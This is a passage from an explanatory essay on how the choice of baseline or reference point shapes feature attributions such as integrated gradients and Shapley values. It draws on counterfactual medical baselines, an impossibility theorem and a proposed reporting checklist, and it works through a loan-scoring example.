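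The analyst also has to decide which output counts as neutral. Suppose a bank's average predicted default risk is 5% and it rejects applicants above 20%. For an applicant with a predicted risk of 12%, contributions measured from the average add up to +7 points and explain why the applicant's risk is above average. Contributions measured from the threshold add up to −8 points and explain why the bank approved the loan.

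### Realism

A third argument is that the reference point should be something that actually occurs, since a model's output is only trustworthy on inputs like its training data. This is a good reason to reject many common baselines. But a realistic input has content, and the baseline was supposed to represent the absence of content. If the baseline for a photograph of a cat is a photograph of a dog, the contributions partly describe the dog. Likewise, an activation from another prompt is realistic but may encode a name from that prompt.

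*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, the 2025 proposal to use healthy scans as baselines, tries to resolve this conflict by removing only the content that matters. The paper requires a baseline to meet three conditions, which together it calls semantic missingness:

- The model's score for the disease is close to neutral.
- The baseline is a plausible scan.
- The baseline is close to the patient's own scan.

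The resulting counterfactual shows how the same patient's scan might look without the disease. The team generated these scans with two kinds of image generator and used the scans as baselines for integrated gradients.

Two propositions support the method. The first concerns a perfect counterfactual, which differs from the scan only in a set S of diseased pixels. With this counterfactual as the baseline, integrated gradients gives zero attribution to every pixel outside S, because those pixels equal their baseline values. By completeness, the attributions inside S then add up to the full difference in output. Giving zero attribution to pixels at their baseline values is now an advantage.

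The proof holds for any set of pixels S, whether or not S contains the disease, provided that the baseline matches the scan everywhere else. If a classifier has learned to recognise a label that one hospital prints on its scans, a counterfactual that keeps the label gives the label zero attribution, however much the classifier relies on it. An attentive user could still notice the problem, because the score of the "healthy" scan would remain high, violating the first condition.

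The second proposition covers imperfect counterfactuals. If CF* is the perfect counterfactual and b is any other baseline, then

‖IG(x; b) − IG(x; CF*)‖ ≤ C × ‖b − CF*‖

where the double bars measure distance. The constant C depends on how steep the model is, how quickly its slopes change and how far the scan is from CF*. A baseline close to the perfect counterfactual therefore can't give a very different attribution. However, the inequality only limits the error from above. In a model that ignores its second feature, a baseline that is wrong by 5 in that feature causes no error, while one that is wrong by 1 in the first feature does. The proposition also takes the attribution from CF* as the ideal, so it can't show that CF* was the right reference point.

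The experiments measured how much of the attribution fell outside the region that experts had marked as diseased. Lower is better:

| Baseline or method | Oesophageal pressure recordings | Chest X-rays | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 85% | 92% | 65% |
| Blurred scan | 89% | 87% | 81% |
| Average over training scans | 83% | 92% | 75% |
| Counterfactual, first generator | 72% | 88% | 61% |
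| Counterfactual, second generator | 75% | 85% | 60% |
| IG2 | 88% | 96% | 91% |

The improvement is consistent but modest, and most of the attribution still falls outside the marked region. *IG2* (2024) also uses a counterfactual baseline, but finds it by following the model's gradients towards another class. It did worse than a zero baseline on all three datasets, but its path also differs, so the baseline may not be the only reason.

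Agreement with experts shows that an attribution is medically plausible but doesn't establish that it describes the model. The team acknowledges that the classifier may use information outside the marked region. The healthy scan is a sensible reference for a doctor who wants to see the disease, but a baseline that preserves everything except the disease could hide the shortcuts an engineer is looking for.

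### The least damage

Optimal ablation chooses the constant that least harms the model's performance. The best argument for it is that no total ablation produces a smaller performance gap, so a large gap can't be the result of an unlucky choice. A small gap doesn't support a similarly general conclusion, because another replacement may do far more damage.

*Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) applies a similar idea to attribution, learning baseline values by minimising a loss. Different starting points led to nearly the same values, except for a few features with several local minima. On a model with known Shapley values, the learned baselines gave more accurate attributions than the alternatives.

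Choosing a value because it is optimal is only as well justified as the choice of what to optimise. Hentschel's neutral prediction is the constant prediction with the smallest loss, so it depends on the loss, as the best constant in an ablation does. The least damaging value can also be the wrong one for the question being studied. An engineer who wants to know what a controller does when a broken sensor returns 0 should insert 0, because any damage it may do is part of what the engineer wants to observe.

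### The question asked

These disagreements suggest that the right reference point depends on what someone wants to know. Merrick and Taly take this view of Shapley values. Philosophers call such explanations contrastive because they answer "why this rather than that?", where the person asking supplies the "that". On this view, zero, the average and the decision threshold belong to different questions, so they are not rival accounts of absence.

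This argument explains more of the earlier disputes than any other. In Hentschel's example of a digit classifier, "why 5 rather than 9?" and "why 5 rather than 4?" need different backgrounds, because they concern different boundaries between classes. The argument extends to the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values. *Shapley Explanations*, an online text on the subject, contrasts two questions from a loan applicant:

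- "What if I resubmit the form with a higher income?" This is about the model. Only the income field changes, so the marginal version fits.
- "What if I earn more?" This is about the world. Someone who earns more may also save more, so the answer depends on how income affects savings.

Answering the second question requires causal knowledge that the model doesn't contain. A conditional reference distribution isn't enough, because it can't distinguish an effect of income on savings from a common cause of both.

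Even a clear question often leaves several possible reference points. "Why did the bank reject me rather than approve me?" could call for a comparison with all approved applicants, with those who only just qualified, or with approved applicants of the same age. Fully specifying the reference point would mean describing an alternative for every feature, and few people have one in mind. Someone other than the person asking may also choose the reference point. A company can choose one that makes its model look fair, and then correctly explain the decision relative to it.

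Sarpong and Commey regard dependence on the baseline as a failure only if a researcher doesn't state the baseline, or calls an attribution canonical when it depends on one. Otherwise, different baselines should give different answers. Avoiding both faults makes an attribution honest, but it is still unhelpful if it answers an unhelpful question.

### Claims that hold for every reference point

An analyst can also avoid choosing a reference point by claiming only what is true under every reasonable one. For example, adding the same constant to a reward model's scores for two responses to a prompt doesn't change the difference between them, so a developer can report that difference without justifying a zero point. However, the difference doesn't show whether either response is good.

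Some attributions have the same property. If a model adds up separate effects of its features, the contribution of feature i is

φᵢ(x) = gᵢ(xᵢ) − (average of gᵢ over the reference distribution)

where gᵢ is the effect of that feature. The average is the same for every input, so it cancels when an analyst compares two people. In the lending example, an applicant who earns 45 gets 15 points more for income than one who earns 30, whatever the reference point. The analyst still can't say whether income helped or hurt either of them.

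The cancellation fails when features interact. In the rectangle example, the output is width times height. With a baseline of (0, 0), width's attribution is 3 points higher for a 4 × 3 rectangle than for a 2 × 3 one, but with a baseline of (0, 3) it is 6 points higher. Most neural networks contain such interactions.

For such models, an analyst can report the range of a contribution over a set of reference points, or only that its sign is the same across the set. Such statements are safer but often weak. In the 2 × 3 rectangle, the width's contribution can be anything from none of the area to all of it, depending on which baseline between (0, 0) and the rectangle itself is used. The analyst also has to choose the set. If it is wide, there may be nothing to report, and narrowing it raises the same problem as choosing a single reference point.

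### An impossibility theorem

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed a little. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that for a broad class of methods, this inference can be no better than guessing. Their theorem has four main conditions:

- The method satisfies completeness.
- The method is linear in the following sense: if a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's contribution is what the method would give for that feature's function alone.
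- The feature is continuous, and the reference distribution puts some probability outside the range of changes that the user cares about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that range with simple straight-line pieces outside it.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values meet the first two conditions, and ordinary neural networks usually meet the last. Now take any two ways the output might behave near the input, such as rising with income or falling with it. A user looks at income's contribution and guesses which one is true. The theorem states that

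(chance of recognising the first behaviour) + (chance of recognising the second) ≤ 1

where each chance is the worst case over all models with that behaviour. A coin flip achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the attribution guarantees nothing better.

The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the input but receive the same attribution. Suppose an applicant earns 50, the baseline is 0, and the user cares about incomes between 40 and 60. Two models use only income, with straight lines between these points:

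| Income | Score in model A | Score in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 40 | 20 | 40 |
| 50 | 30 | 30 |
| 60 | 40 | 20 |

Completeness gives income a contribution of 30 − 10 = +20 in both models, but a raise would increase the applicant's score in model A and lower it in model B. A rule that predicts the direction of this change from the contribution alone must treat the two models alike. If it predicts an increase with probability q, it is right about A with probability q and about B with probability 1 − q, so its average accuracy across the two models is 1/2.

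The general proof does the same for any contribution and any pair of behaviours. It fixes the behaviour inside the range, then adjusts the function outside it so that the average over the reference distribution produces the desired contribution. Linearity ensures that the other features, which have no effect in these models, don't interfere.

The theorem applies to every reference point that meets the third condition, so an analyst can't avoid it by finding a better average, a better blur or a more neutral output. But it doesn't show that all baselines are equally good, or that the attributions are wrong. In both models, the score is 20 points higher at an income of 50 than at 0. The error is using a comparison with a distant reference point to predict the effect of a small change. The theorem concerns what a user can infer from any one method, although Sarpong and Commey take it to mean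 that disagreement between methods is unavoidable.

The third condition also allows an exception, which supports choosing the baseline to fit the question asked. If the user wants to know what would happen at an income of 55, the analyst can use the same application with only the income changed to 55 as the baseline. That baseline lies inside the range, so the theorem doesn't apply. The contribution is f(50) − f(55), which is −5 in model A and +5 in model B. This answers the question, though it amounts to running the model twice and subtracting.

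The theorem covers the worst case, so attributions might be more reliable on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They checked whether attributions could show the direction of a feature's effect, or show whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. For integrated gradients, a baseline that set each feature to its minimum generally worked better than one that set it to its average, but both were often near chance. The researchers conclude that nobody can know the right baseline in advance without strong knowledge of the data and the model.

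Simple gradients, which have no baseline, did much better on some of the tabular tasks but were also close to guessing on images. Gradients are reliable for questions about very small changes. For larger changes, the researchers recommend running the model on many altered inputs. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a model is sensitive to ten pixels, such as those in a watermark. The check never flags an insensitive model and detects more than 90% of sensitive ones, provided that the output can't change too abruptly.

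### Reporting a result

If no argument singles out one reference point, readers need to know which one an analyst used and how much depends on it. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature attribution:

| Part | What to report |
|---|---|
| The question | 1. The model and the output to explain<br>2. What counts as a feature, and any processing of the display<br>3. The baseline or reference distribution |
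| The method | 4. The value function or perturbation distribution<br>5. The path or sampling scheme<br>6. Which axioms hold<br>7. The number of steps or samples, random seeds and uncertainty |
| The evidence | 8. A sanity check, such as whether the attribution changes when the model's weights are randomised<br>9. A measure of faithfulness and a measure of stability<br>10. Known failure modes that may apply |

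The third item requires a description of the specific baseline, not just the word "baseline". In one of their examples, the entry for an image classifier specifies a copy of the input blurred over 30 pixels, and in another, the entry for a credit model specifies 1,000 reference samples from the training data. They offer the checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard.

The checklist makes an attribution reproducible, but it doesn't include results under a second reference point, which an analyst can add with little extra work. It helps to choose the reference points before computing anything, tie each one to a question, and report the model's output at each so that readers can see which difference in output the contributions explain.

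For the rejected applicant with an income of 30 and debts of 40, such a report might begin with the model (income minus debts, approval at 10), the score (−10) and the method (exact Shapley values, with no sampling). It would then give the contributions under each reference point:

| Question | Reference point (income, debts) | Score there | Income | Debts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why not the score of a blank form? | Zeros (0, 0) | 0 | +30 | −40 | −10 |
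| Why below average? | Average applicant (50, 25) | 25 | −20 | −15 | −35 |
| Why below the threshold? | Percentile rule (40, 30) | 10 | −10 | −10 | −20 |
| Why rejected when others with this income were approved? | Approved applicants with an income of 30 (average debts 10) | 20 | 0 | −30 | −30 |

The finding could read, "Debts lowered the score under all four reference points. Income raised it, lowered it or made no difference, depending on the comparison." Shortening this to "debts always count against the applicant" would be wrong, because a baseline of (60, 50) also lies on the threshold and gives debts a credit of +10.

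The applicant may mainly want to know how to get the loan. The analyst can find out by running the model on changed applications, which requires no reference point beyond the application itself. The applicant would qualify by cutting debts from 40 to 20 or by raising income from 30 to 50, with the other entry unchanged.
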